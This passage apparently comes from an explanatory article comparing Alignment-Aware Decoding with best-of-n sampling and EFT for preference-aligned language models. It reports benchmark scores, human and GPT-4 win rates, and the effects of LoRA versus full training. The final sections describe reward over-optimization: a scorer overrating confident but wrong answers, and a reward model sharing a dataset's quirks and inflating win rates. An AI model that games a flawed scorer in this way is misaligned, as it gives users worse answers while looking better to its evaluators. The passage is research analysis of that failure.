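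Best-of-2 was a weak baseline in these tests because sampling lowered the quality of its answers, and choosing between them with a poor scorer sometimes didn't make up for the loss. With the 0.6B model on Skywork, best-of-2 scored −5.18, below the −3.73 of a single greedy answer. In a test with 40 human raters and a 3B model, people preferred Alignment-Aware Decoding to best-of-2 in 73.5% of comparisons, but to greedy decoding in only 58.7%. If the test's 502 judgements were evenly divided among four such comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for the 58.7% runs from about 50% to 67%.

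On Skywork, best-of-4 sampling matched Alignment-Aware Decoding but used about twice the computation. On Argilla and Nectar, even best-of-50 did not match it.

The most convincing comparison used OLMo-2, a family of open models whose developers had already trained them with DPO. GPT-4 Turbo, which was not used to select the best-of-2 outputs, rated the Alignment-Aware Decoding output above the best-of-2 output on 64.6% of 805 prompts for the 7B model and 65.2% for the 13B model.

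The models in the table were trained with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights. When Berdoz and colleagues instead updated all the weights of a 1B and a 3B model, Alignment-Aware Decoding still beat best-of-2 in 11 of 12 comparisons, but usually by less, and EFT overtook it on HH-RLHF for both models. They explain that full training absorbs more of the preferences into the model, which leaves less for subtraction to amplify.

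With models trained by PPO, the method beat best-of-2 on Argilla and Nectar, but on Skywork it scored only 3.02, compared with 10.4 for best-of-2 and 7.22 for greedy decoding. Best-of-n has no comparable weakness because it does not depend on a log-ratio between two models.

### Over-optimizing a scorer and over-guiding

Both approaches can make answers worse if pushed too far. With best-of-n, the risk grows with n, because a larger set is more likely to contain an answer that the scorer overrates. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers have a flaw that earns them the highest rating, such as a confident tone that hides an error. Best-of-2 returns one of these answers 2% of the time, best-of-16 15% of the time, and best-of-100 63% of the time.

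Best-of-n limits the damage a bad scorer can do. It only chooses among n ordinary samples, so it can make any kind of answer at most n times as common. If a model writes something dangerous once in 10,000 answers, best-of-16 will return such an answer at most 16 times in 10,000.

Guidance has no such limit. A mask excludes absurd tokens such as "NetMessage", but unlikely choices can still accumulate. If ten tokens each had a probability of 5%, the model would have written that sequence about once in 10 trillion attempts. Excessive guidance can therefore produce garbled or repetitive text, while an overrated answer from best-of-n usually still reads like the model's normal output, which makes its fault harder to notice.

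Subtraction can also over-optimize a reward. Alignment-Aware Decoding follows the preferences that DPO learned from a dataset, including any quirks in them, and a reward model trained on the same dataset may share those quirks. On Nectar, the reward model scored the method's answers above those from best-of-2 in 70% of comparisons for the 0.6B Qwen model and 74% for the 4B one. With GPT-4 as the judge, those win rates fell to 48% and 50%, and the rates for the two Llama models fell from 95% to 76% and from 93% to 72%. On Skywork, the win rates from GPT-4 and the reward model differed by at most two points for all four models.
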